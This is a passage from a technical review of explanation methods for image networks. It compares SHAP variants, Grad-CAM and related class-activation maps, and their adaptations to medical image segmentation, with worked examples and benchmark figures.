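How the image is divided into regions also affects how much total credit an object gets. In the lesion-and-mark model, with a background that has neither, the lesion and the mark get equal credit when the lesion is one region. Suppose the lesion is cut into two regions instead. If the model can recognize a lesion from either half, the two halves and the mark are interchangeable, so each gets 0.27 and the lesion as a whole gets 0.53. If the model needs both halves, the mark gets 0.53 and the two halves together get 0.27.

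### Estimating the values

Even with a few dozen regions, there are too many groups to test them all. Lundberg and Lee's general method, Kernel SHAP, tests a sample of groups and fits a linear model to the scores:

*g*(*z*) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ*z*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if region *i* is present and 0 if it is absent. An earlier method, LIME, also fits a linear model to altered inputs, but its designers chose the weight of each input by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values if the fit includes every group and gives group *S* the weight

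π(*S*) = (*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, |*S*|) · |*S*| · (*n* − |*S*|)]

where C(*n*, |*S*|) is the number of groups of that size. With ten regions, a group of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a group of five has a weight of about 0.0014. The weight is infinite for the empty group and the full group, which forces the fit to match those two scores exactly.

Kernel SHAP is slow because it runs the model once per background image for each group, so 1,000 groups and 100 background images take 100,000 runs. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a network that recognized handwritten digits.

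Their faster method for neural networks, Deep SHAP, computes credit for the simple components of the network and passes it backwards from output to input, layer by layer, instead of testing groups of regions. According to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025), the version in the standard software package, shap, uses the network's internal gradients to do this and still needs a background dataset. Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values by assuming that the inputs are independent and treating the nonlinear components as linear.

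Sundararajan and Najmi point out that Deep SHAP can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network multiplies three inputs that are all 1, with a background of 0. If it first multiplies *x*₁ by *x*₂ and then the result by *x*₃, Deep SHAP gives *x*₃ half the credit and the other two a quarter each. If it starts with *x*₂ and *x*₃ instead, *x*₁ gets half. The Shapley value gives each input a third in both cases.

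Expected gradients, which the package offers as its Gradient Explainer, gradually blends a background image into the real one and measures gradients along the way:

φᵢ = E[(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∂*f*(*x*′ + *a*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ]

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the image, *x*′ is a randomly chosen background image and *a* is a random number between 0 and 1. With a single background image, this is an older method called integrated gradients. Each random draw takes one forward and one backward pass through the network and covers every pixel at once, so the method can score individual pixels with a moderate amount of computation.

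Expected gradients does not estimate quite the same quantity as the Shapley value, because it fades in the whole image at once, whereas the Shapley value switches regions on one at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two approaches on the function (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ with inputs of 5 and 1 and a background of 0. Integrated gradients gives the inputs 180 and 36, in proportion to their size, and the Shapley value gives them 170 and 46. They also note that with a black background, integrated gradients uses only darker versions of the image, while the Shapley value requires less realistic mixtures of black and original pixels.

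### Partition SHAP and the shape of the regions

The package's Partition Explainer, or Partition SHAP, reduces the computation by using Owen values, which extend the Shapley value to players grouped into teams. When a player's effect is measured, every other team is either wholly present or wholly absent. Partition SHAP forms the teams by cutting the image in half across its longer side, then cutting each half in the same way, and so on. To find the credit of a region in the left half of the image, it measures the region's effect with the whole right half present and with the whole right half absent, then averages the two.

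Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write this as

Ω(*Q*, *T*) = ½ Ω(*Q* ∪ *T*₂, *T*₁) + ½ Ω(*Q*, *T*₁)

where *Q* is everything already present, *T* is the current area, *T*₁ is the half of *T* that contains the region and *T*₂ is the other half. When an area is not to be split further, its pixels share equally the change in score that the area produces by joining *Q*.

Following all the cuts to a depth of *d* takes on the order of 4ᵈ runs of the model. In practice, the user sets a limit, such as 500 runs, and the software keeps splitting the area with the highest total credit. An area where positive and negative contributions cancel has a low total, so the software may never split it.

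Owen values can correct the distortion caused by cutting the lesion in two. If the two halves are grouped together, the lesion and the mark get 0.4 each, whether the model needs one half or both. But if a straight cut through the image groups one half of the lesion with the mark, the mark gets 0.2 when either half is enough and 0.6 when the model needs both. The result depends on where the cuts fall, and Partition SHAP places them without regard to the image's content.

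Two methods from 2026 try to choose better regions. ShapBPT starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges two neighbouring areas, preferring pairs with a narrow range of colours, a small area and a short perimeter. The resulting tree of areas replaces the straight cuts. Rashid and colleagues tested the method in seven experiments with classifiers, an object detector and other image models. It consistently outperformed Partition SHAP at matching object outlines and on tests that measure how the output changes when the highlighted areas are hidden or revealed. In a further study, 20 people ranked maps by how much the maps helped them understand a prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and Partition SHAP in 6%.

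The preferences and the overlap with outlines mostly measure plausibility. ShapBPT uses the image's colours to choose its areas before running the model, so its maps tend to have object-shaped edges whatever the model does. Guided Backpropagation produced a neat image of a bird for a similar reason. One of the seven experiments avoids this problem by replacing the network with a formula whose output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible. In that experiment, a map that matches the object is also faithful, because the output depends on exactly those pixels.

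O-Shap, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses the model's output to form its regions. It divides the image along detected edges, runs the model on each segment with the rest masked, and merges neighbouring segments that get similar scores. This works well when either half of a lesion is enough on its own, since each half then scores 0.8. If the model needs both halves, each half alone scores 0, as does healthy tissue, so the scores give no reason to merge the halves with each other rather than with the tissue around them. The researchers' proof that their regions stay consistent from one level to the next assumes that a merged region scores about the average of its parts, but here the halves score 0 and the whole lesion scores 0.8.

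On a set of photographs with outlined objects, O-Shap matched the outlines better than ordinary SHAP, with an average IoU of 0.34 against 0.28, but SHAP matched the objects' bounding boxes better, by 0.61 to 0.47. With a ResNet-50, O-Shap took 2.5 seconds per image and SHAP took 3.7. On a brain scan, O-Shap's map concentrated on the tumour while SHAP's was scattered, and the researchers treat the scatter as a flaw. It may be one, but the scattered map would be faithful if the network had used tissue elsewhere in the brain.

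### Independent or conditional replacement

Filling absent regions from background images ignores what the rest of the image looks like. The alternative is to fill them with something that fits the regions still present. If *x*_S stands for the regions that remain and *X*_R for the random contents of the others, the two value functions are

independent: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_R)]

conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_R) | *X*_S = *x*_S]

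Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because that version is hard to compute, they approximated it with the independent one, which treats features as unrelated. Features in images are plainly related, so it matters which version is right.

Independent replacement puts half of one patient's brain next to half of another's. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, argues that the model's output means little for implausible combinations that never occurred in training. The pathology review raises a similar objection to masking, because a blacked-out patch of a microscope slide is not tissue and distorts the resulting map.

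Conditional replacement avoids such images but can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with a model that has two inputs, always equal to each other, and uses only the first. In terms of the scans, suppose that the model outputs 0.8 for a lesion and 0 otherwise, and pays no attention to the mark. Half of all scans have both lesion and mark, and the other half have neither. For a scan with both:

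| | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| *v*(nothing present) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *v*(*L* present) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *v*(*T* present) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| *v*(both present) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Credit for *L* | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Credit for *T* | 0 | 0.2 |

The two columns differ in the row where only the mark is present. Every marked scan has a lesion, so conditional replacement fills in a lesion, and the mark gets the credit for it. The dummy axiom does not prevent this because it guarantees zero credit only to a player that adds nothing to *v*. The mark adds nothing to *f*, but it does add something to the conditional *v*.

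Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model trained on real data to predict the progress of diabetes. The model used only three of its ten input measurements. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven, whereas Shapley values with a fixed background gave them none. They also found that conditional values fail when data are sparse. If every measurement of a patient is unique in the data, fixing any one leaves only that patient to average over. The first measurement fixed therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over all possible orders gives the ten measurements equal shares. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to cause this.

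Images are an extreme case, because two scans almost never have identical pixels across a whole region. Conditional replacement therefore needs a second model to generate plausible contents for the absent regions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the true conditional distribution is typically unknown and has to be approximated. The map therefore also depends on the second model. If that model was trained on the first hospital's scans, it will fill in whatever usually accompanied the visible regions in those scans.

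Janzing and colleagues conclude that independent replacement is the correct definition, not just a convenient approximation. They treat explanation as a question about how the model's inputs cause its output. To find the effect of some inputs, we should therefore set them by hand and let the others vary as they normally do. Pasting a mark onto a scan does not create a lesion, even if seeing a mark is normally evidence of one. On this view, the SHAP software was right to replace features independently, and it is a mistake to try to improve it with better conditional estimates.

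Researchers who prefer the conditional version disagree. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the axioms of probability. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that the alternatives put too much emphasis on the model's algebra and too little on the statistical structure of the data. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another proposed approach, which generates the absent features according to the causal relations among the features and therefore requires knowing those relations.

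Much of the disagreement arises because the two versions measure different things. Conditional values describe what can be inferred about the likely output from the visible regions, directly or indirectly. Independent values describe how the output responds when someone changes the regions, so they are the ones to use for finding out what a network relies on, as Janzing and colleagues argue. Implausible images are still a concern, because a network's response to a patchwork of two brains may have little to do with its behaviour on real ones. Neither version settles the original lesion-and-mark example, where the lesion or the mark alone is enough for an output of 0.8, so both versions give the same credit.

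### Do Shapley values measure importance?

Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness theorem does not guarantee a unique explanation in this setting, because the axioms determine only how to share a given *v*, and the many ways to define *v* produce very different explanations. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend using a single, explicit background, and they prove a separate uniqueness theorem for that version with additional axioms.

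They also object that averaging over a background can violate symmetry. If a model adds two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and both equal 2, they get different credit when their background averages differ. Janzing and colleagues reply that the credit should differ, because the input further from its average does more to explain why the output is unusual, and an input exactly at its average explains nothing.

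Kumar and colleagues go further in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), arguing that Shapley values have mathematical properties we may not want in an explanation and fall short of what people expect from one. They think the game that defines Shapley values does not suit the purposes people use the values for. They advise against Shapley values except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

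Lundberg and Lee had reported evidence for SHAP on the second point. They asked people to divide the credit in small, fully described cases. In one, three men answered five, four and no questions correctly, and together they earned $5 because the best score was five. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, the method on which Deep SHAP builds. This shows that people find the rule fair when they already know how the payoff works. It doesn't answer Kumar and colleagues, because people who look at a saliency map don't know how the network works and want to find out.

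Huang and Marques-Silva criticize Shapley values with counterexamples that rely on a strict definition of relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it would lose the guarantee. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents cases in which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value, cases in which a relevant feature has a value of zero, and cases with both at once. It also presents cases in which an irrelevant feature has a larger value than a relevant one.

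The last case can arise in a small model with two inputs, *A* and *B*, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If *A* is 1, the output is 1. If *A* is 0, the output is 4 when *B* is 0 and 0 when *B* is 1. When both inputs are 1, *A* alone guarantees the output, so *A* is relevant and *B* is irrelevant. Fixing *A* first lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, while fixing *A* after *B* raises it from 0.5 to 1, so the two effects cancel and *A* gets zero. Fixing *B* first lowers the expected output by 1, while fixing *B* after *A* has no effect, so *B* gets the average, −0.5. The inputs are independent, so conditional replacement would give the same result.

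A defender of SHAP can answer that Shapley values and Huang and Marques-Silva's notion of relevance measure different things. A Shapley value describes how far a feature moves the output from its average, and *B* does move it when *A* is unknown. Relevance in their sense is about guaranteeing an output. On this defense the mathematics is sound, but a feature with a score of zero can still be important. *A* scores zero because it has two effects of equal size and opposite sign, which cancel.

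*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones even in functions whose inputs and outputs are only 0 or 1, and that such functions exist for any number of inputs. The problem therefore does not depend on unusual values, such as the outputs of up to 4 in the model above. The paper does not establish how common these functions are, so its counterexamples do not show how often a SHAP map of a real image network makes this error.

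### Class activation maps as Shapley values

Grad-CAM is not defined using game theory, but Cai (2025) found a close connection between the two in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*. Cai treats the activations of all channels at each location in the activation grid as one player. A player is absent when its activations are zero, and the payoff is the target score.

Suppose we approximate the score by a straight line, using the gradients at the actual image. Each location then adds the same amount to every group, namely

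φ(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) · ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

No averaging is needed, so this is its Shapley value. It is also the HiResCAM formula before clipping, and Grad-CAM gives the same result at the last convolutional layer of a network with global average pooling. For the raw class score of such a network, the straight-line approximation is exact, and the ordinary class activation map gives the Shapley values of the grid locations, up to scale. The earlier result that the map adds up to the score minus its bias then follows from the efficiency axiom.

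So for many common classifiers, Grad-CAM and SHAP use the same rule to divide credit, but apply it to different games. Grad-CAM's players are grid locations, and its background is a grid of zeros, which may not correspond to any possible image. Like SHAP, Grad-CAM has a background problem, but its users can't choose the background.

When the score is not a straight line, the approximation can fail badly. We can write the lesion-and-mark model's output as 0.8(*l* + *t* − *lt*), where *l* and *t* are 1 if the lesion and the mark are present. With both present, both gradients are zero, because a small change in one has no effect while the other stays at 1. The approximation therefore gives both zero credit, although their Shapley values are 0.4 each.

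Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds a second-order term that accounts for pairs of activations acting together:

*W* = *U*′ − ½*X*ᵀ*H*

*U*′ contains the gradients, *X* the activations and *H* the second derivatives of the score. Each activation's credit is the activation multiplied by its weight in *W*. In the example, the second derivative with respect to *l* and *t* is −0.8, so each region gets 0 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.4, which is exactly right. ShapleyCAM then averages the weights within each channel, as Grad-CAM does, while a variant, ShapleyCAM-H, keeps them separate.

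The payoff matters here as much as it does in SHAP. Cai shows that if Grad-CAM explains the probability of class *c* and not its raw score, the map before clipping becomes

*E*(probability of *c*) = *p*_c Σₖ *p*ₖ(*E*_c − *E*ₖ)

where *k* runs over the other classes, *p* is a class's probability and *E*_c and *E*ₖ are the maps of the raw scores. Areas that support two classes equally cancel out, which supplies the comparison that raw scores leave out. But when the network is almost certain, every *p*ₖ is close to zero and the map fades away. This happened with a photograph of an axolotl that a ResNet-18 classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Cai therefore explains the sum of the raw score and the logarithm of the probability.

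The second-order term needs only one more backward pass. For 50,000 photographs and a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM took 30 minutes, ShapleyCAM 40 minutes and Score-CAM more than 32 hours. But ShapleyCAM improved only slightly on Grad-CAM, scoring 78.77 out of 100 on a combined measure of map quality with the ResNet-50, compared with 78.64. Both used the layer just before global average pooling, where Grad-CAM's first-order calculation already works best.

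## Adapting Grad-CAM and SHAP to segmentation

A segmentation network produces one score per class for each pixel, so a scan of 256 by 256 pixels with two classes, "lesion" and "background", has 131,072 scores. Grad-CAM and SHAP each explain a single target score. Users usually get that score by picking a set of pixels and summing or averaging one class's scores over them.

### Choosing the target pixels

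Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, introduced Seg-Grad-CAM, which replaces the class score in Grad-CAM with a sum over a chosen set of pixels *M*:

*y* = Σ *y*(*i*, *j*), over all pixels (*i*, *j*) in *M*

Here *y*(*i*, *j*) is the raw score of the chosen class at pixel (*i*, *j*). The rest of the calculation stays the same. Averaging over *M* instead of summing gives the same map, because the final rescaling removes the constant factor.

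For a network that outlines lesions, the usual choices of *M* lead to different questions:

| Pixels in *M* | What the map is about | Needs a reference mask? |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | The lesion score at that pixel | No |
| Predicted mask | The area the network labelled "lesion", rightly or wrongly | No |
| True mask | The area that should have the label, whether found or missed | Yes |
| Whole image | The lesion score everywhere, including all the healthy tissue | No |

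Vinogradova and colleagues tried the two extremes on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. When *M* was a single pixel of the class "flat", which covers surfaces such as roads, the map mostly highlighted other pixels of that class. Such a map can even highlight areas that have no influence on the chosen pixel, because the pixel only determines the channel weights, which apply to the whole image.

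When *M* was the whole image and the class was "sky", the brightest area was a tree. The researchers suggest that trees may be highly informative about where the sky is. Alternatively, the tree may be bright because it affects the sky scores of pixels that are not sky, which the sum also includes. The problem is worse for small objects. A lesion of 100 pixels supplies only 0.15% of the terms in a sum over 65,536 pixels.

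### One weight for each location

Seg-Grad-CAM is poor at distinguishing two objects of the same class because Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over the whole grid. Suppose a 2 by 2 grid has one lesion at the top left and another at the bottom right, and one channel has an activation of 4 at each lesion and 0 elsewhere. If *M* is the first lesion, the gradient might be 1 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. The channel's weight is then 0.25, and the map has a value of 1 at both lesions. If *M* is the second lesion, the gradient might be 1 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, which gives the same map.

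Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, in *Seg-XRes-CAM* (2023), addressed this by averaging the gradients over small windows:

*L* = max(0, Σₖ Up[Pool(∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ)] · *A*ₖ)

"Pool" replaces the gradients in each window with their mean or maximum, "Up" enlarges the result to the size of the grid, and the dot multiplies the two grids location by location. With mean pooling, a window as large as the grid gives Seg-Grad-CAM. A window of one location gives the HiResCAM formula, which in the example produces 4 at the chosen lesion and 0 at the other. Rheude and colleagues independently proposed this version and called it Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM.

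The evidence that these maps are better is mostly visual. In a street scene shown by Rheude and colleagues, Seg-Grad-CAM highlighted the sky, trees and road as well as the cars, while their method highlighted only the cars. On a dental X-ray and a kidney scan, their maps stayed close to the chosen tooth or tumour. This makes the maps more plausible but does not test whether they are faithful.

Hasany and colleagues compared their maps with those of RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. The areas RISE marked as important matched those of Seg-XRes-CAM more closely than those of Seg-Grad-CAM. This is somewhat better evidence, because RISE measures the network's response, but they compared the maps by eye and on only a few sample images. RISE needed 2,000 runs of the network per explanation, while Seg-XRes-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass.

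Hasany and colleagues also ran the network on only the highlighted part of an image. Mean pooling sometimes kept so little of the image that the network no longer found the object. Maximum pooling kept more and gave a higher Dice score against the original prediction. The map therefore also depends on the window size and the pooling rule.

This problem matters for the network at the second hospital because multiple sclerosis usually produces many lesions in one scan. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) extends Grad-CAM++ and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) to produce a separate map for each lesion.

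### Layers, skip connections and maps that repeat the mask

Many medical segmentation networks follow the U-Net design. The first half, the encoder, repeatedly shrinks the grid of activations to its smallest size, at the bottleneck. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the grid back to the size of the image. Skip connections copy activation maps from the encoder to the decoder stage of the same size, so fine detail can bypass the bottleneck.

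For classifiers, users normally apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, but in a U-Net this produces a map with almost no new information. In the standard design, the final step computes each pixel's score from the activations at that pixel alone:

*y*(*i*, *j*) = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The gradient for channel *k* is therefore *w*ₖ at every pixel in *M* and zero everywhere else. If *M* is the predicted mask, Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM gives the positive part of *y*(*i*, *j*) − *b* inside the mask and zero outside it, so its map is the mask shaded by the network's scores. Seg-Grad-CAM gives the positive part of *y*(*i*, *j*) − *b* over the whole image, whichever pixels are in *M*. Both maps correctly describe the last step of the calculation, but neither shows which parts of the image produced the activations used in that step.

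Vinogradova and colleagues found that as they moved from the bottleneck towards the output, their maps looked more like the class scores and the predicted mask. They found the bottleneck more informative, and later users have mostly used it too. Maps from the bottleneck may still centre on the object, often because the object's own pixels affect its label most. A map that repeats the mask can therefore be faithful but give the user little information beyond the mask itself.

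Maps from the bottleneck are coarse. Four halvings reduce a 256 by 256 scan to a 16 by 16 grid, so a lesion of 100 pixels can fit inside one grid cell. Rheude and colleagues report that their method fails when low-resolution images make the bottleneck too small, which is common with 3D scans because computer memory is limited. Bottleneck maps also leave out everything that reaches the decoder through skip connections. HiResCAM's proof of faithfulness does not apply to these maps, because many nonlinear layers follow the bottleneck.

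In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026) applied seven CAM methods to a single U-Net that locates the tips of cracks in metal. The maps for the same prediction differed considerably between methods, more than is usual for classifiers. The maps also changed with the layer and the target score. The researchers suspect that skip connections are partly responsible, but they did not test this.

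In tests that obscured parts of the input, the four gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM, produced more faithful maps than Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM, which don't use gradients. This result comes from one network and one task.

### SHAP with regions as players

SHAP needs no change to its formula, only a suitable payoff. The players are regions of the image, as before, and the payoff for a group *S* can be the average probability of the class over the target pixels when only the regions in *S* are present:

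*v*(*S*) = (1/|*M*|) Σ *p*(*i*, *j*), over all pixels (*i*, *j*) in *M*

Another option is the Dice score between the masks predicted from the original and altered images, which Hasany and colleagues used to weight the random masks in RISE. This score can disagree with the average over *M*. If hiding a region lowers the lesion probability from 0.9 to 0.6 throughout the mask, the average falls by 0.3, but Dice remains 1 because every pixel in the mask is still above 0.5. If hiding the region instead creates a false lesion elsewhere, Dice falls but the average does not change.

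A user with a reference mask could compute Dice against that mask instead. The credits would then add up to the difference between the network's accuracy on this scan and its accuracy on the background. A region would get negative credit if its presence tended to make the predicted mask worse.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation, especially in 3D. A scan is often too large for the network to process at once, so the software runs the network on overlapping patches and combines the results. If a scan takes 100 patches, testing 1,000 groups takes 100,000 runs. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Brioso, Sichili and colleagues, 2026) limits the calculation to a chosen part of a CT scan and the surroundings that can affect it. It also stores the original output for each patch and reuses it when the hidden regions do not touch that patch.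 This reuse saved 15% to 30% of the computation, so the method still requires many network runs.

Brioso and colleagues also compared regular blocks with organ-shaped regions. The blocks often did better on tests that alter the image, but the organ-shaped regions were easier to interpret clinically. A radiologist can make more sense of being told that the liver raised a score than of being shown a dozen blocks that each contain some liver and some of its neighbours.

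Shapley values take much less computation when there are few players. In *Here Comes the Explanation*, Ren, Heras Rivera and colleagues (2025) apply them to segmentation from several MRI contrasts, which are images of the same anatomy made with different scanner settings. If each contrast is one player, four contrasts form only 16 groups, so the software can test them all. The explanation shows which contrast mattered, but not which part of the image did.

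### Three kinds of segmentation error

Suppose the network correctly marks a lesion of 100 pixels but also marks 20 pixels of healthy tissue elsewhere. If *M* is the whole predicted mask, the false positive supplies only a sixth of the terms in the target score, so the map mostly reflects the real lesion. To explain the false positive, the user should include only those 20 pixels in *M*, which requires knowing that they are wrong.

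The map then shows what raised the lesion score in that area. It may highlight the healthy patch itself, which tells the user that something in the patch raised the score, but not what. It may also highlight something away from the patch. Brioso and colleagues found organ-shaped regions particularly effective for showing what drove false positives.

If the network misses the only lesion in a scan, the predicted mask is empty. The sum over *M* then has no terms, so all the gradients are zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank. Dice also fails as a SHAP payoff, because comparing two empty masks means dividing zero by zero. To get an explanation, the user has to supply the true mask or at least mark the area where the network should have predicted a lesion, which they have no reason to do if they don't know about the lesion.

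Even with the true mask, the map is easy to misread. Suppose the raw lesion score averages 1 over the missed lesion and the background score averages 3. Grad-CAM shows what raised the lesion score to 1, and rescaling makes the map as bright as one for a detected lesion. The map may therefore highlight the lesion even though the network labelled it "background". To see why the network chose "background", the user could explain the background score minus the lesion score. SHAP can show regions that lowered the lesion score as negative credit, which Grad-CAM clips to zero.

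*Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation* (Gipiškis, 2025) gives an example of how little such a map may add. A U-Net segmented a photograph of a fruit poorly, and an Ablation-CAM map showed that the network had failed to pick up the fruit's suture line, the groove along its side. Gipiškis offers this as an explanation of the poor result. The map locates the failure inside the network but does not explain why the network missed the groove in that photograph.

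**A misplaced boundary.** In the earlier example, the network marks 100 pixels, and a radiologist at the second hospital marks those and 50 more around them. To explain the difference, *M* should contain only the 50 extra pixels. If the lesion is round, these form a ring little more than one pixel wide. A bottleneck map with cells of 16 by 16 pixels cannot separate the ring from the lesion. The map also leaves out the skip connections, and much of the detail that determines the boundary may pass through them.

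SHAP has a similar difficulty unless its regions are very small. With either method, the radiologist's drawing affects the map only through the choice of *M*. The map for those 50 pixels would look the same whether the network's segmentation was too small or the radiologist's drawing was too large.

### Looking for the context behind an error

A map that only highlights the object doesn't show how the surroundings affected the label. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) introduced grid saliency, which is designed to show this. The method keeps the object visible, replaces everything around it with a constant colour, and searches for the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the network's original prediction.

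The user marks the object with a mask *R*, which can be any area, including one that the network labelled wrongly. The software then looks for a map *K*, with values from 0 (replaced) to 1 (kept), that minimizes

λ‖*K*‖₁ + ‖*R* · max(*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*_K), 0)‖₁ / ‖*R*‖₁

Here *f* gives the score of the predicted class at each pixel, *x* is the original image, and *x*_K is the image with only the object and the surroundings in *K* visible. The norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. The first term penalizes keeping a lot of the image, the second penalizes a drop in the score inside the object, and λ sets the balance between them. If the object alone is enough for the prediction, the map can be empty.

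In one photograph, a network labelled a cow as a horse. Grid saliency highlighted the context responsible, and when Hoyer and colleagues removed the surroundings, the network labelled the animal a cow. They concluded that the network had learned from its training data that horses are more likely than cows to appear on roads. The edited image is good evidence that the surroundings caused the error. Their explanation of why is plausible, but confirming it would require counting the cows and horses on roads in the training images, or retraining the network on a different mix.

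Hoyer and colleagues tested the method more strictly on artificial images, where they knew the answer. Each image showed a handwritten digit on two background textures, one in the upper half and one in the lower. In the biased training sets, a particular digit always appeared with a particular texture. Networks trained on these sets did worse on that digit when the textures were random, so they had learned to use the texture.

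More than 90% of the context that grid saliency highlighted fell in the half with the telltale texture. Three gradient-based methods, including a version of integrated gradients, put about half of their highlighting there, no better than chance. The researchers did not test Grad-CAM or SHAP.

They then applied grid saliency to 500 street photographs from Cityscapes and measured which objects the highlighted context belonged to. The table gives the shares for people on bicycles or motorcycles ("riders") and people on foot ("persons").

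| Correct label | Network's label | Bicycle | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 11% |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 24% |
| Person | Person | 3% | 22% |
| Person | Rider | 18% | 13% |

The network seems to use bicycles to recognize riders, and its errors fit that pattern. But the table's rows describe different people in different photographs, and the misclassified riders may also have been smaller or partly hidden, so the table alone does not establish that a lack of bicycle context caused the errors. A single pedestrian pushing a stroller allows a more direct comparison. The network labelled the pedestrian's head, shoulders and arms "rider" and the rest "person". The map highlighted the arms and the stroller's handles, which look rather like a bicycle's, for the wrongly labelled part but not for the correctly labelled part.

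### A benchmark for segmentation maps

In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on two collections of everyday photographs, Pascal VOC 2012 and SBD. The three pretrained networks were DeepLabV3 and FCN, both built on ResNet-50, and the smaller LRASPP, built on MobileNetV3. For each image, they chose the object class with the most pixels and used its true mask as *M*. The target score *s* was the average probability of that class over the mask.

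The deletion test covers the 20% of pixels inside the mask that the map scores highest with a mean value, and measures the relative drop in the target score:

target drop = (*s* before − *s* after) / *s* before

A large drop suggests the highlighted pixels mattered. The leakage test does the same with the highest-scoring 20% of pixels outside the mask and takes the absolute value of the change, so a smaller change is better. Sakib and colleagues also divide the off-target change by the target drop to get a leakage ratio. To test stability, they slightly alter each image with noise, blur, a flip or a change in brightness or contrast, and measure the correlation between the old and new maps.

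They compared Seg-Grad-CAM, Seg-XRes-CAM without pooling, and a simple "region hiding" method that covers one square of a 14 by 14 grid at a time and records the drop in *s*. For the last two methods, the table gives averages over 11 runs on SBD and six on VOC.

| Measure | Seg-XRes-CAM, SBD | Region hiding, SBD | Seg-XRes-CAM, VOC | Region hiding, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target drop (higher is better) | 0.223 | 0.453 | 0.287 | 0.522 |
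| Off-target change (lower is better) | 0.268 | 0.177 | 0.982 | 0.249 |
| Stability (higher is better) | 0.978 | 0.827 | 0.978 | 0.821 |

Region hiding did about twice as well on the deletion test, while Seg-XRes-CAM was more stable and much faster. Sakib and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and stability that visual inspection would not reveal. However, the deletion test favors region hiding, which builds its map by covering parts of the image and recording the drop in the same score that the test uses. High stability alone also doesn't show that a map is faithful, since a map that never changed would get a perfect stability score.

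A fourth method, Dual-Evidence Attribution, combines the two maps:

*A* = 0.65 · *A*_g · (1 + 0.35 · *A*_r) + 0.35 · *A*_r

*A*_g is the gradient-based map and *A*_r is the region-hiding map. The combination beat Seg-XRes-CAM on the deletion test in all 17 runs and was more stable than region hiding. However, it takes at least as much computation as region hiding, because it needs the complete region-hiding map as well as the gradient-based one. The researchers did not run significance tests.

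The ranking also depends on the test. When Sakib and colleagues started from a blank image and restored the highest-scoring pixels, Seg-Grad-CAM did best on both datasets. On SBD, it raised the target score by 0.281, compared with 0.226 for Seg-XRes-CAM, 0.114 for the combined method and 0.097 for region hiding. They attribute this result to the test giving higher scores to broad maps, and do not rank the methods by this test alone.

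The off-target figure of 0.982 for Seg-XRes-CAM on VOC comes mostly from DeepLabV3, whose figure is about 2.565, compared with 0.265 for FCN and 0.116 for LRASPP. A probability cannot fall by more than 100%, so a relative change above 1 must be a rise. In some images, covering pixels outside the object must therefore have more than doubled the class's probability inside it. That probability must have started below 0.5, as it would where the network had largely missed the object. Because *M* is the true mask, the average includes these failures, and dividing by a very small starting probability can make them dominate it.

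Leakage in those images may not be a fault in the map. If covering the surroundings changes the score, the network's output depends on them, and a faithful map should highlight them. In the photograph of the cow, a map confined to the animal would show no leakage outside the mask, but it would omit the context that made the network call the cow a horse.

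## Tests of whether a map reflects the network

Researchers usually don't have a correct map to compare a saliency map with, so they test faithfulness indirectly. In some tests, they change the network or the image and check whether the map or the output responds as it should. In others, they compare the map with a radiologist's outline, another method's map or random noise. An unfaithful map can do well on any of these tests, and the reason differs from test to test.

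### Randomizing weights and labels

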